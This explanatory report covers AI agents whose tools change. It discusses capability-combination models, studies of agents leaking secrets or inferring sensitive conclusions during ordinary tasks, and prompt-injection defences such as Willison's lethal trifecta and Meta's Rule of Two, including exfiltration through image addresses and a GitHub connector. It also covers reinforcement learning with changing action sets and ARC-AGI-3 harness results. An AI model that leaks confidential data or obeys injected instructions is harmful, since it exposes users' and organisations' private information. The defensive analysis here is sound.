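A developer usually learns what a tool does from its description, which may be incomplete. For example, Adam and colleagues altered a tool described only as writing content to a file so that it also sent usage statistics over the network. The change imitated a recent leak in the agent OpenClaw. A developer who wrote rules from the description would leave out the network connection, and the computed closure would make a dangerous configuration look safe. An unnecessary rule, by contrast, causes only a false alarm.

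Automatic analysis of a tool's code can find hidden effects of this kind. Adam and colleagues built a prototype that does this for tools written in the programming language Rust, but it can't analyze what happens inside shell commands, databases or web services. The code of a commercial tool may also be unavailable. Spera reports a result on learning the rules from records of past runs in the paper's abstract, but lists the problem as open in the closing section.

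The model also assumes that a new capability never removes a danger. Its rules can't include "unless" conditions, so under the model every subset of a safe set is safe, and removing a tool can do no harm. A tool that blacks out confidential figures is an exception, because removing it from an assistant that reads files and posts to the web would make leaks more likely.

### Are capabilities all-or-nothing?

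The closure model classifies agents only by whether they can leak data. Agents that can leak may still differ considerably, as a joint test by the AI safety institutes of Korea and Singapore shows. In *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Baek, Noh and colleagues gave three unnamed models twelve realistic tasks with no attacker involved. Each institute built its own test environment and ran every task ten times with each model. Many of the tasks required the agent to take information from a private source and pass part of it to a wider audience, so they tested reading and sending tools together.

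One task is much like the Brown case. The agent had to move build settings from a private code repository to a public one and leave out the passwords and keys embedded in them. In the Korean institute's runs, two of the models met every criterion for doing the task correctly, and the third met 81.4% of them. But no model met all the safety criteria in more than 10% of its runs. A run failed if it broke even one safety criterion, so some of the failed runs may not have published a key.

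In another task, a customer pressed the agent for confidential details about a supplier. In the Singapore institute's runs, two AI models did the job correctly every time but never met all the safety criteria, while a third met all of them every time. Across the six tasks the institute designed, the third model was fully safe in all 60 runs, and the other two were fully safe in 31 and 33. All three had the same tools and therefore the same closure. Spera's formal model describes what an agent could do with its tools, whereas these figures measure what it tends to do. A version in which rules apply with some probability would fit the data better, but Spera leaves the main questions about that version open.

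Baek and colleagues didn't repeat any task with a tool removed, so their results can't show how much danger a particular tool added. The results do show that an agent may leak in ordinary use when its combination of tools allows it, and that a few runs without a leak are weak evidence that the agent won't leak.

### Harmless facts that add up

In *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More*, Qiao, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied secrets that no single source contains, unlike the single-file secrets in the earlier examples. In their example, an employee asks an assistant to prepare a weekly expense report. The bank statement shows a restaurant charge, and the calendar shows a matching lunch. The contact list identifies the guest as a recruiter for a competitor, and the search history includes a query about non-compete agreements. The assistant concludes that the employee may be looking for another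 job and says so in the report, which goes to the employee's manager.

One study used 1,000 invented tasks to test this. Each task gives the model six tools, two to five of which return information the task requires. Each of those results also contains a fragment of a sensitive conclusion. The conclusion follows only from the combined results, as in a rule with several inputs. Six models completed 98.0% of the tasks on average and disclosed the conclusion in 88.6%. With reasoning turned on, four of the models still disclosed it in 81.4% of cases.

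These rates are weak evidence about everyday use, as Qiao and colleagues acknowledge, because the researchers started from each sensitive conclusion and worked backwards to a request that would lead the model through all the fragments. The results are more useful for judging possible remedies. A score that combines task completion with non-disclosure averaged only 20.4 out of 100, and adding privacy warnings to the prompt raised it by about 3.4 points. Restricting each tool separately wouldn't help much either, because the task needs all of their results.

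The same thing can happen when the information is split between several agents. *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (2025) describes a case in which one agent has a table matching ID numbers to names and another has a table matching the same numbers to products. A hostile agent that questions both can link people to products, even though each answer looks harmless on its own. A second reading tool can therefore add a privacy risk to the office assistant even if that tool can't send anything.

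### How many combinations are there?

An agent with 10 tools can make a series of five calls in 10⁵ = 100,000 ways, if we count only which tool it calls each time. With 11 tools, the number is 11⁵ = 161,051. The 61,051 new sequences all use the added tool at least once. Even a developer who had tested every sequence before the change would have 38% of the new total left to test.

This count greatly overstates the work. Many sequences call the same tool five times or combine unrelated tools. Suppose one of the 11 tools reads private files and another posts to the web. The agent can leak a file this way only if it reads before it posts, which happens in 11,051 of the sequences, or about 7%. All of these contain the same two steps plus three other calls. If we count sets of tools instead of sequences, the new tool adds only ten pairs and 45 groups of three, few enough for a developer to review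 and choose which to test.

Most combinations that do achieve something new are also harmless. Spera examined 900 multi-tool task records from two public benchmarks and found that 42.6% contained at least one step requiring several capabilities at once. Booking a flight only after checking both the price and the visa requirements would be such a step. The figure is approximate because an automatic rule identified these steps, and it measures how often such dependencies occur, not how often they cause safety incidents.

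In another respect, the count is too low, because each of the ten pairs of tools can behave differently with different files, arguments and requests. The count treats every call to a given tool as the same, so it doesn't distinguish the harmless version of the Brown session from the one that exposed the key.

### Rules that forbid combinations

Because nobody can list every dangerous combination, some practitioners use simple rules that forbid the worst ones. The best-known rules address prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in an email, web page or other text that an agent will read. Language models can't reliably distinguish these instructions from the user's. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025), Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", warns against combining the three parts of the "lethal trifecta": access to private data,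 exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. He explains that an attacker can use the untrusted content to give the agent instructions and the external connection to receive the stolen data.

In the closure model, this attack is a rule with three inputs, and removing any one of them stops it. Companies have usually fixed reported cases by closing the route through which the data left. Users who connect tools from different suppliers don't get this protection, because no supplier controls the whole combination. Sometimes a single connector supplies all three inputs. Willison describes a GitHub tool server that could read public bug reports written by anyone, open private repositories and publish proposed code changes. External communication is easy to overlook, since even loading an image can send data to an attacker in the image's web address.

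Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns a similar list into a design rule. An agent should have no more than two of three properties within a session: it processes untrustworthy input, it has access to sensitive systems or private data, or it can change things or communicate externally. An agent that needs all three must have supervision, such as a person who approves its actions. An agent may also change configuration during a session, for example by browsing the internet first and then losing its ability to communicate externally before it opens any internal systems.

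The table applies both rules to the office assistant.

| What the assistant can do | Willison's trifecta | Meta's rule | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read trusted staff files and post | Incomplete | Allowed | It publishes a confidential figure by mistake |
| Read public web pages and post, with no private data | Incomplete | Allowed | Hidden instructions on a page put an attacker's text on the company's website |
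| Read staff files and public web pages, and post | Complete | Needs supervision | The reviewer approves a post without reading it |

The first row is the original example, and both rules permit it. The rules guard against attackers, but the agents in the Brown case and the Korea-Singapore test mishandled data while carrying out ordinary requests. Meta states that its rule does not sufficiently protect against agents' mistakes or excessive privileges. An accidental leak requires only two capabilities, whereas theft by prompt injection requires three.

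In *New prompt injection papers*, Willison himself, posting as simonw (2025), raised the problem in the second row, which is that untrusted input and the ability to change things can do harm together even without private data. He added that an exception for this pair would spoil the rule's simplicity. The third row depends on the reviewer, and Meta warns that users may confirm a request blindly.

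A stricter rule could forbid any agent from both reading private data and communicating externally. This would prevent the accidental leak but also stop the assistant from turning an internal memo into a public announcement. Information-flow control is more selective because it tracks where data came from and restricts where it may go. The harness could let the assistant post the opening hours but block anything drawn from the salary file. Someone still has to label the files correctly. Once the model has read both files, it is also hard to tell which one a sentence came from, so a cautious system may have to block the whole post.

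*Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), a survey of privacy in language-model agents, recommends information-flow control as the most useful single measure. It is the only mechanism in the survey that addresses both leaks through combination and inferences drawn over a session. The survey also found that every benchmark it examined tests only one place where data can escape, such as a database, the agent's memory or its tools, so those benchmarks can't measure how well information-flow control would protect an agent that uses all of these in one task.

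## How can a learning system cope when its set of actions changes?

The office assistant can use its posting tool at once, because its language model can read the tool's written description. Many learning systems can't do this. A program that controls a walking robot or recommends videos usually learns by trial and error when each of its actions is useful, so it has no experience with an action that its developers add later. Researchers in reinforcement learning and robotics have studied how such a system can start using a new action, or keep working after losing an old one, without relearning everything.

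### One output per action

In reinforcement learning, a system repeatedly observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action and receives a number called a reward. Its policy gives each action a probability in each state, and training adjusts the policy to raise the total reward. The standard mathematical description is a Markov decision process, in which the set of actions A is fixed. The process also has a set of states S, the probability P(s, a, s′) that action a in state s leads to state s′, a reward function R, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

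When a system chooses among separate actions, its policy is usually a neural network whose last layer has one output per action. Ye, Li and colleagues (2023) point out in *Action Pick-up in Dynamic Action Space Reinforcement Learning* that the number of parameters in this layer depends on the number of actions, so the network can't choose a new action until someone changes the layer.

A learning system needs more than an extra output to cope with a new action. Suppose a delivery cart in the company's mail room can move north, south, east or west, and that in a certain spot its policy network scores east at 2 and the other directions at 0. The network turns scores into probabilities by raising the constant e to each score and dividing by the total, so the cart goes east 71% of the time. Its developers now add a fifth action with an untrained output, which happens to score 1. The cart takes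 the new action 21% of the time and goes east only 56% of the time, although its training gave no evidence that the new action is any good there. Further training would correct the score, but only after many trials in different spots. The developers could also retrain the whole policy, which discards what the cart has already learned, or leave the new action out, which loses any benefit it could have brought.

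### Actions as points in a space

Chandak, Theocharous and colleagues (2020), in *Lifelong Learning with a Changing Action Set*, proposed a way to keep the old knowledge. They extend the standard Markov decision process to a lifelong one, L = (M₀, E, D, F). M₀ is an ordinary decision process that starts with no actions. Actions then arrive in batches between episodes. F gives the probability that a batch arrives before a given episode, and D describes which actions it is likely to contain. After the kth change, the system faces the process Mₖ, which adds the new batch to the earlier actions and keeps everything else the same.

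Every possible action, including those not yet available, has a position e in a space E. The position encodes what the action does. If the action is recommending a tutorial video, e could represent the video's topic, difficulty and length. The system receives only a label, a = φ(e), and has no access to e or the function φ.

The positions are useful only if neighbouring actions have similar effects. Chandak and colleagues therefore assume that there is a constant ρ such that, for any state s and any two positions e₁ and e₂,

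‖P(s′ | s, e₁) − P(s′ | s, e₂)‖₁ ≤ ρ‖e₁ − e₂‖₁.

The left side measures how much the two actions' effects differ. It is 0 if the effects are identical and 2 if the actions have no outcome in common. The right side is ρ times the distance between the actions.

This assumption limits how much a system can lose by not having every action. Let V* be the expected total reward of the best policy that could use every action in E, and let Vₖ be that of the best policy after k changes. Then

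V* − Vₖ ≤ γρεₖRmax / (1 − γ)²,

where Rmax is the largest possible reward in one step and εₖ is the greatest distance from any possible action to its nearest available neighbour. (The theorem as printed measures only distances among available actions, but the proof needs this broader definition.) If new batches can come from anywhere in the space, εₖ shrinks towards zero and later batches make less and less difference. The limit is a loose one, however. With γ = 0.9, the value in two of the paper's three experiments, it rules nothing out unless ρεₖ is below 0.2, so every possible action would need a close substitute among the available ones.

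To exploit the space, Chandak and colleagues split the policy in two. The first part, β, looks at the state and picks a point in an estimated version of the space. The second part, a map written φ̂, turns that point into one of the available actions. Since β always produces a point, its size doesn't depend on the number of actions, and only the map needs new parameters when a batch arrives. Their algorithm, LAICA, goes through four steps after each change:

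1. It carries over both parts of the policy and adds parameters to the map for the new actions.
2. It performs random actions and records each one along with the states before and after it.
3. It trains an auxiliary model to estimate, from the two states, which point in the space would lead from one to the other. At the same time, it trains the map to turn that point into the action the system actually took.
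4. It freezes the map and improves β by ordinary reinforcement learning.

The third step uses no rewards. It is a prediction task with known answers, which typically takes far fewer trials than reinforcement learning. Performance tends to dip when new actions arrive because the system hasn't yet learned when to use them. Retraining the map first keeps the dip small. The system still has to improve β afterwards, but it doesn't have to start over.

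### A new action that fits, and one that doesn't

For the mail-room cart, an action's position could be the distance it moves the cart, in metres east and north. East is then (1, 0) and north is (0, 1). The cart needs to reach a shelf to the northeast, and β outputs the point (0.9, 0.8). Suppose for simplicity that the map always selects the nearest action, measuring distance as the eastward difference plus the northward difference. (LAICA's map gives each action a probability instead.) East is 0.1 + 0.8 = 0.9 away and north is 0.9 + 0.2 = 1.1 away, so the cart goes east.

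The developers now add a diagonal move. A few random trials show that it takes the cart one metre east and one metre north, so the map places the move at (1, 1), only 0.3 from the point that β picked. The cart starts using the diagonal in this spot although β hasn't changed.

Suppose the developers instead add a gripper for picking up parcels. Closing the gripper doesn't move the cart, so the map places this action at (0, 0). That is 1.7 from the chosen point, so the cart keeps going east. What it has learned about moving doesn't help it decide where to grip, and if its state consists only of its coordinates, it can't tell whether it is holding a parcel. The developers would have to change what the cart observes and train it on what is effectively a new task.

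Chandak and colleagues acknowledge that there is very little hope of using past experience when new actions bear no relation to the old ones. They don't expect LAICA to work well when, for example, a shop adds a completely new category of product. Whether two actions seem related also depends on what the state includes. A system that observed only the text of a document would see no difference between saving it as a draft and posting it on a website, although posting makes the text public.

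### Results with growing and shrinking action sets

Chandak and colleagues tested LAICA on a maze with 256 moves and on two recommendation tasks, one with 1,498 video tutorials and the other with 1,843 tools in a media-editing program. For the recommendation tasks, they simulated users from records of real clicks, about 29 million for the tutorials and 1.75 billion for the tools. In each of the three tasks, they randomly split the actions into five equal batches and released one batch at a time. They compared LAICA with a policy that started from scratch after each change and with one that kept its parameters and added outputs for the new actions.

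The better of two versions of LAICA performed almost twice as well as either alternative on all three tasks. The policy with added outputs kept its old skills but made poor use of the new actions. In the maze, where nearly all the reward came from reaching the goal, it failed completely in some runs.

LAICA was already ahead before the second batch of actions arrived, so part of its advantage didn't come from handling change. Chandak and colleagues attribute this early lead to faster learning in a structured space. Dividing the actions into batches at random also helped, because it made each new batch resemble the earlier ones, as their theory requires. But in practice, an upgrade often adds an action to do something the old ones couldn't.

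The random trials are also a practical obstacle. After each change in the maze, LAICA used 500 random runs of up to 150 steps each, for a total of up to 75,000 moves. This is easy in a simulation, but a deployed recommender would have to show random tutorials to real people, and an office assistant that explored its posting tool this way would publish whatever it tried.

Ye and colleagues note that adding less useful actions can slow training, because the system spends time exploring them. They select new actions before training by comparing them with combinations of actions from the best earlier policy, and they report faster learning than with the alternatives in two simulated environments. By design, this filter favours actions that resemble what the system already does, so it would probably exclude the cart's gripper.

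LAICA's experiments only added actions. Its design allows for removal, and Chandak and colleagues suggest that the map could substitute the remaining action with the most similar effect, but they didn't test this. In *Action-Adaptive Continual Learning*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025) distinguish four kinds of change: the system gains actions, loses actions, swaps some of them, or has all of them replaced. They study gains, losses and sequences that combine the two. Their method also places actions in a learned space according to their effects. When the system gains actions, the network grows new outputs. When it loses actions, the network blocks their outputs but keeps the parameters in case the actions return.

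Pan and colleagues also address catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses old skills as it learns new ones. Their method penalizes changes to the parameters that mattered most for earlier action sets. They report that it outperformed popular methods in three environments. Like Chandak and colleagues, they assume that an action available both before and after a change has the same effects. A software update that changes what a tool does but not its name would break this assumption, and the system would keep using the old position for what is now a different action.

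### Using unseen actions without retraining

LAICA tries out its new actions and then trains further. In *Generalization to New Actions in Reinforcement Learning*, Jain, Szot and Lim (2020) set a harder goal, which is to use new actions well at the first attempt. The system trains on one set of actions, 𝔸, and the researchers then test it on sets A drawn from a separate collection, 𝔸′, that it has never used. The aim is to find a policy π(a | s, A) that maximizes

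E[Σₜ γᵗ⁻¹R(sₜ)],

the expected discounted reward averaged over these unseen sets. The set A appears in the policy as an input, so the system receives a new list of options along with the state.

The system also needs information about its available actions. Jain and colleagues supply recordings of what each action does outside the task, which don't show how to solve the task itself. In CREATE, a physics puzzle they built, the player places ramps, fans, trampolines and other tools to steer a ball to a goal. The recordings show a test ball striking each tool 1,024 times, from different directions and at different speeds.

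One network condenses all the recordings of an action into a list of numbers, c. For each available action, the policy then computes a score f(cᵢ, s) from that list and the current state, and it converts the scores into probabilities:

π(aᵢ | s, A) = exp f(cᵢ, s) / Σⱼ exp f(cⱼ, s).

The same function f scores every action, so the network can handle a list of any length and score an action it has never taken. During training, Jain and colleagues gave the system a different random selection of actions in each episode and rewarded it for varying its choices. When they made all the training actions available at once, the system did better in training but worse with new actions, because it had come to rely on a few of the training actions.

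They tested the method on CREATE, which has 2,111 tools, and on three other tasks, which were stacking blocks of 810 kinds, crossing a grid by choosing from 1,024 five-step moves, and recommending items from 10,000 products. The recommendation task came with ready-made product descriptions, so it tested only the policy. In each case, they used about half the actions for training and other actions for the final test. The method did better with unseen actions than the alternatives in all six main comparisons, three of which were CREATE puzzles.

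One of the alternatives trained an ordinary policy, then replaced each action the policy chose with the most similar new one. It did well in training but poorly with new actions. Tools that behave alike overall can differ in the one respect that matters for a puzzle, so overall similarity is a poor guide to usefulness. The substitute that Chandak and colleagues suggest for a removed action could fail for the same reason.

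Jain and colleagues measured how much training their method saves by training other policies directly on the new tools in one CREATE puzzle. A policy that started from scratch needed about 3 million steps to match what theirs achieved with no practice. An ordinary policy that kept its earlier training, apart from a new final layer, needed more than 1 million. Their own policy quickly improved on its initial score after practising with the new tools. A test run when a tool is first added can therefore understate what a system will do with it after some practice.

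The policy did gradually worse as the new tools became less like the training tools. In one test, it trained on tools such as trampolines and cannons and then had to use fans and conveyor belts. It still solved a reasonable share of the puzzles, but the gap between training and test performance was wider. Some failures came from misreading a recording, such as getting a belt's direction wrong, and others from putting a suitable tool in slightly the wrong place.

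This result is consistent with Chandak and colleagues' pessimism about unrelated actions, because the tools were related in that a fan and a trampoline both push a ball. The recordings showed each tool's effect as the ball's path, which the policy also had to control. Recordings of a ball could not have shown how to use a tool that did something else.

### Robots that lose part of their bodies

When a robot is injured, its controller can still send a command to a broken leg, but the command no longer has the effect it had in training. Josh Bongard, Victor Zykov and Hod Lipson built an early robot that worked out its own structure and used this knowledge to recover from injury. According to Scientific American, Bongard wanted the robot to make few test movements because earlier robots might have made hundreds of thousands after an injury, and a planetary rover that did so could damage itself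 further or fall off a cliff.

A robot described in 2006 had four legs, eight motorized joints and sensors that measured the tilt of its body. It started with no model of how its parts fitted together. It made a random movement, recorded how its body tilted, and generated 15 simulated bodies that could explain the result. It then looked for the movement whose outcome these models disagreed about most, because testing it would rule out the most models. After 16 rounds, it used the best model to work out how to walk in simulation, then walked the same way on its real legs.

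The researchers then removed the lower part of one leg. The robot resumed testing from its previous model, looking for changes in the size of its limbs. After 16 more movements, its estimate of the damaged leg's 9.7 cm length was off by 2.2 cm on average. With randomly chosen movements, the average error was 4.6 or 5.6 cm, depending on how the robot scheduled its modelling. The new model was good enough for the robot to find a different gait and move forward again. At five seconds per movement, the physical tests would take about 80 seconds, but each experiment also required around 300,000 simulations. Before the injury, the robot had inferred the correct arrangement of its parts in only 13 of 30 attempts, and the researchers used the most successful of these as the starting point for recovery.

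In *Robots that can adapt like animals*, Cully, Clune and colleagues (2014) enabled a six-legged robot to adapt to damage without diagnosing it. Before the robot went into use, they simulated millions of ways of walking and stored about 13,000 good ones in a map, arranged by how much of the time each leg touched the ground. The map also held a predicted speed for each gait. When the robot detected that it had slowed down, it tried the most promising gait and measured the result. It then revised its predictions for that gait and similar ones, so a single failure could rule out a whole group of gaits that relied on the injured leg. The robot stopped searching when a gait reached at least 90% of the highest speed still predicted for any other.

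The table gives the median speed in metres per second, compared with a standard gait that engineers had designed for the intact robot.

| Condition | Standard gait | Gait found by trials |
|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| One leg shortened by half | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| One leg without power | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| One leg missing | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Two legs missing | 0.05 | 0.17 |

Across the four kinds of damage, recovery took a median of 66 seconds and eight trials. Cully and colleagues also disabled joints of a robotic arm in 14 ways, and the arm usually learned to reach its target again in less than 30 seconds. The robots recovered so quickly because they only had to find which of the behaviours stored in the map before the injury still worked. Without the map, a standard search method that adjusted the walking robot's 36 gait settings directly found no gait that worked. The map can only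 help with behaviour that its designers thought to include, so it covers the loss of a leg well but would contain nothing about a newly fitted gripper.

### One controller for many bodies

Any trial takes time and carries some risk, so a controller that could work in an altered body immediately would be safer. *Towards Embodiment Scaling Laws in Robot Locomotion* (2025) examines whether training on many different bodies can produce such a controller. The researchers generated 1,012 simulated robots with two, four or six legs, and varied their proportions, the number of knees and how far the joints could bend. They set aside a fifth of the robots for testing, trained a separate controller for each of the others, and then trained a single network to imitate all of those controllers.

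The network handles different numbers of joints much as Jain and colleagues' policy handles different lists of tools. It receives a description of each joint and applies the same function to every joint to produce a command. Earlier researchers had tested this design on only 16 robots.

Training on more robot bodies made the network better at walking in bodies it had never controlled. Increasing the share of available training robots from 5% to 100% could double the reward on unseen robots of the same type. The improvement levelled off at about 100 training bodies for four-legged and six-legged robots but continued for two-legged robots. Adding more kinds of body helped more than collecting more data from a few.

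The final network then controlled two real robots, the four-legged Unitree Go2 and the two-legged Unitree H1, without further training. When the researchers reduced the range of one of the Go2's rear knees by 20%, it walked with a stable limp. This damage is much milder than a missing leg, but the robot needed no recovery trials. Training the individual controllers beforehand took about five days on 160 graphics processors, and training the combined network took another week on a single, more powerful processor.

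All these tests involved walking, so they don't show whether a robot could use a new limb for a different purpose. The network also depends on an accurate description of the robot's joints. If a knee broke and nobody updated the description, the network would control the robot as if the knee still worked. Cully and colleagues' robot avoids this problem because it only needs to detect that it has slowed down.

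## Can language-model agents learn unfamiliar tools or build their own?

The network that learned to walk in many robot bodies needs an accurate description of each new body's joints. Language-model agents similarly depend on descriptions of their tools, but a description may be wrong or leave out something that the agent can discover only by using the tool.

### How an agent learns a tool, and how long it remembers

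Suppose the company's website rejects titles of more than 60 characters, but the description of the office assistant's posting tool doesn't mention the limit. The assistant submits a long title, gets an error message, and tries again with a shorter one. It has now learned about the tool from the description and by trial and error, but this knowledge exists only in the model's context, and the model's parameters stay the same. The harness normally discards the context when the session ends. The next session starts with the same description but without the error message, so the assistant may make the same mistake again.

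The assistant can prevent this by recording the limit in a file that the harness loads at the start of every session. The knowledge then lasts until someone changes or deletes the file, and a different model can use it too. But the note can go out of date, and the assistant might keep shortening its titles long after the company has removed the limit.

Developers can also train the model further on examples of the tool in use. This changes the model's parameters, so the knowledge persists across sessions and takes up no room in the context. Training is slower and more expensive than writing a note, and correcting what the model learned usually takes more training. If the tool later changes, the model may keep making calls in the old format even when the new description is in its context.

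### Wrong names and descriptions

Small models, at least, don't rely entirely on tool descriptions, since their scores drop a lot when tools get new names. *Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools* (2025) tested several on RoTBench, a 2024 benchmark that corrupts the names of tools and their arguments to varying degrees. Llama-3.1-8B scored 58.1% with the original names and 31.9% when the names were spelled backwards or replaced with random strings.

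At the next level of corruption, which shuffles names among the tools, Llama scored 48.6%. It seems odd that misleading names would do less harm than meaningless ones. The paper attributes this to shuffled names still looking like the names models saw in training. But *One Task, Many Interfaces* (2026), which also uses RoTBench, says that only about half of the items at this level have shuffled tool names, and the rest have altered arguments. If Llama did as well on the items with altered arguments as it did with the original names, its score on the shuffled items would be about 39%, so the recovery may be much smaller than it looks.

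*One Task, Many Interfaces* also replaced every tool name with a neutral identifier based on its position in the list, leaving the descriptions unchanged. This narrowed the gap between clean and corrupted lists for every model, and by more than half for several. Much of the damage therefore comes from models relying on a bad name even when the description is good.

Bad descriptions also do harm. *AgentPerturb* (2026) made 67 changes to the tools of one model, Hunyuan-3-High, ranging from edits to a single field to the addition or removal of whole tools. Replacing descriptions was the smallest kind of edit, but it lowered the success rate most and caused the largest increase in the cost of successful runs. Removing a tool, such as one for reading text files, lowered the success rate by only about five points, as did listing a tool that didn't exist, such as one for compressing folders. This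 is probably because an agent notices when a tool is missing or a call fails and can look for another way, while a wrong description may give it no sign of a problem. The ranking could differ for other models or edits.

Even an accurate rewording of a tool's description can stop an agent from using the tool. *AgentRobustBench* (2026) describes a model that correctly called a tool named OrganizationMembers until the researchers paraphrased its description, leaving the name unchanged. The model then reasoned that the tool only listed members and couldn't filter them by travel, and it answered without calling any tool.

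Some failures in such tests may be artefacts of the scoring. In another *AgentRobustBench* case, a user asks for the capital of Brazil. The researchers added a tool with an abbreviated name, cou_info.cap, and made it the only correct answer. The model scored zero for calling country_info.capital, which was still on the list and might have worked in real use.

Tools often change after an agent is in use. For example, a supplier might rename an argument or require a different date format without changing what the tool does. *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift* (2026) handles such changes by adding software that checks each call the model produces and repairs calls that no longer fit. *One Task, Many Interfaces* instead trains the model to behave consistently when the same task comes through different interfaces. *Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools* leaves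 the model unchanged and renames the tools, generating names from their descriptions and choosing ones that match what the model learned in training. That method relies on accurate descriptions, so it would not help with a badly described tool.

### Learning by acting in ARC-AGI-3

The tests above all give the agent some written description of its tools, but ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 puzzle games from the ARC Prize Foundation, gives none. The paper that introduced it, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), describes a player who sees a 64-by-64 grid of cells in 16 colours and chooses one action per turn. Each game allows some or all of seven actions: five keys, an undo command and selecting a cell by its coordinates. The system prompt states that the model is playing a game and should win, that the final action in its reply will be executed, and that the whole reply will carry over to the next turn. The model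 must work out what each key does and what counts as winning.

Pressing keys at random rarely works. Apart from the easy opening levels, the designers rejected any level that random play could win more than once in 10,000 attempts. The games also use no words, numbers or familiar symbols, so a model can't guess what an object does from what it resembles.

The score depends on both success and the number of actions. An agent scores (h/a)² for a completed level, where h is the number of actions people typically need and a is the number the agent took, with a cap slightly above 100%. Taking twice as many actions as a person earns 25%. The official test stops an agent at five times the human number, where a completed level would earn 4%. Later levels count for more, and the score for a game can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed. A total of 30% therefore doesn't mean that the agent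 won 30% of the games.

When the foundation says that people can solve 100% of the games, it means that at least two of the ten members of the public who tried each game completed it. Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders estimate in OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the average tester would score 48% on the 25 public games.

### Six months of scores

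The best ARC-AGI-3 score for the March 2026 release was Claude Opus 4.6's 0.50%, according to the paper's April revision. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported the figures first published in March, which had Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview leading with 0.37%. Progress was slow at first. GPT-5.5 reached 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.8 reached 1.5% before GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%, according to Alberto's *OpenAI GPT-5.6*. On 24 July, ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reported a score of 30.16% for Claude Opus 5. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% in one that used OpenAI's own context management, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

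All of these scores come from games that the foundation keeps private, but by the time it tested Opus 4.8, it had reworded the system prompt to explicitly invite models to carry information forward. According to ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation did not retest the six earlier models, which would have cost an estimated $40,000. The clearer prompt may account for some of the early gains, but it is very unlikely to explain a rise from 0.5% to 62.7%.

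Training may account for more of the improvement. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Anthropic had not explained Opus 5's jump and calls targeted training a plausible cause. It also reports independent tests that suggest narrower gains. If developers have trained models on many similar games, the scores partly measure practice at this kind of puzzle.

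### Where the learning happens

A model's parameters don't change during a game, so whatever it learns about that game has to be in its context or in another record that the harness keeps. In the standard harness, the model can keep notes in its replies, but the harness discards its private reasoning after every action. The harness also drops the oldest messages once the history exceeds 175,000 characters. Bigio and Sanders found that GPT-5.6 Sol therefore had to work out the game again at every turn. It could see its recent moves and brief notes but not the plans behind them.

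They changed two settings to match those OpenAI already used in its own products. The harness kept the model's reasoning from turn to turn and summarized a long history (which OpenAI calls compaction) instead of cutting off the beginning. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as many tokens. They published only the combined result, so the contribution of each setting is unknown. Some coverage compared the 38.3% with Opus 5's 30.2% on the private games, which are harder.

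ARC Prize then built a second harness, the Provider Adapter, that uses these features, and tested Astra in both at six levels of reasoning effort. This setting controls how much the model reasons before it acts. The table gives the scores on the private games and the cost of each run to the nearest thousand dollars.

| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, standard harness | Cost, Provider Adapter |
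|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra did better in the Provider Adapter with reasoning turned off than in the standard harness with maximum reasoning. Across the games Astra solved in both harnesses at the same effort, it also used 49% fewer tokens in the Provider Adapter.

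The last two rows offer a clue to what went wrong in the standard harness, where Astra scored twice as high with no reasoning as with a little. A model without private reasoning may do more of its thinking in its visible reply, which the standard harness preserves. A model that thinks privately and writes a short note loses most of its work at each turn. ARC Prize doesn't test this explanation, but it fits Bigio and Sanders's account.

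The 37-point gap therefore suggests that much of what Astra learns about a game is in its working record, which a harness can discard. The model still matters a great deal, because keeping the record helps only if the model has worked out something useful. Scores in the standard harness rose by 62 points between Opus 4.6 and Astra, and GPT-5.6 Sol reached only 38.3% on the easier games even with both memory features.

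People disagree about which score to use. ARC Prize thinks a future general intelligence should be able to decide for itself what to write down, and its standard harness tests every company's model under the same conditions. OpenAI trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning available and recommends testing them that way. ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet, quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, accepts general settings that are open to all of a company's customers, provided testers report the settings and costs, but rejects harnesses built for the benchmark. For someone deciding whether to use an agent, the relevant score comes from the harness the agent will run in. Several outlets compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, but those scores came from different harnesses.

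The foundation had good reason to distrust specialized harnesses. In early tests, a research team at Duke University built a harness around three public games. It lets the model search its own history by running Python code. On a variant of another game, the harness raised Opus 4.6's score from 0.0% to 97.1%, which shows that the model could read the grid and use the controls well enough. On yet another game, the score stayed at 0.0%, so a strategy that suits one game may help little in another.

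By the end, Astra was also learning quickly by human standards. With maximum reasoning in the Provider Adapter, it used fewer actions than the median successful human player on 96% of levels. *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (2026), which recorded people thinking aloud as they played, found that people and language-model agents both frequently tested hypotheses, but people more often explored without a definite hypothesis.

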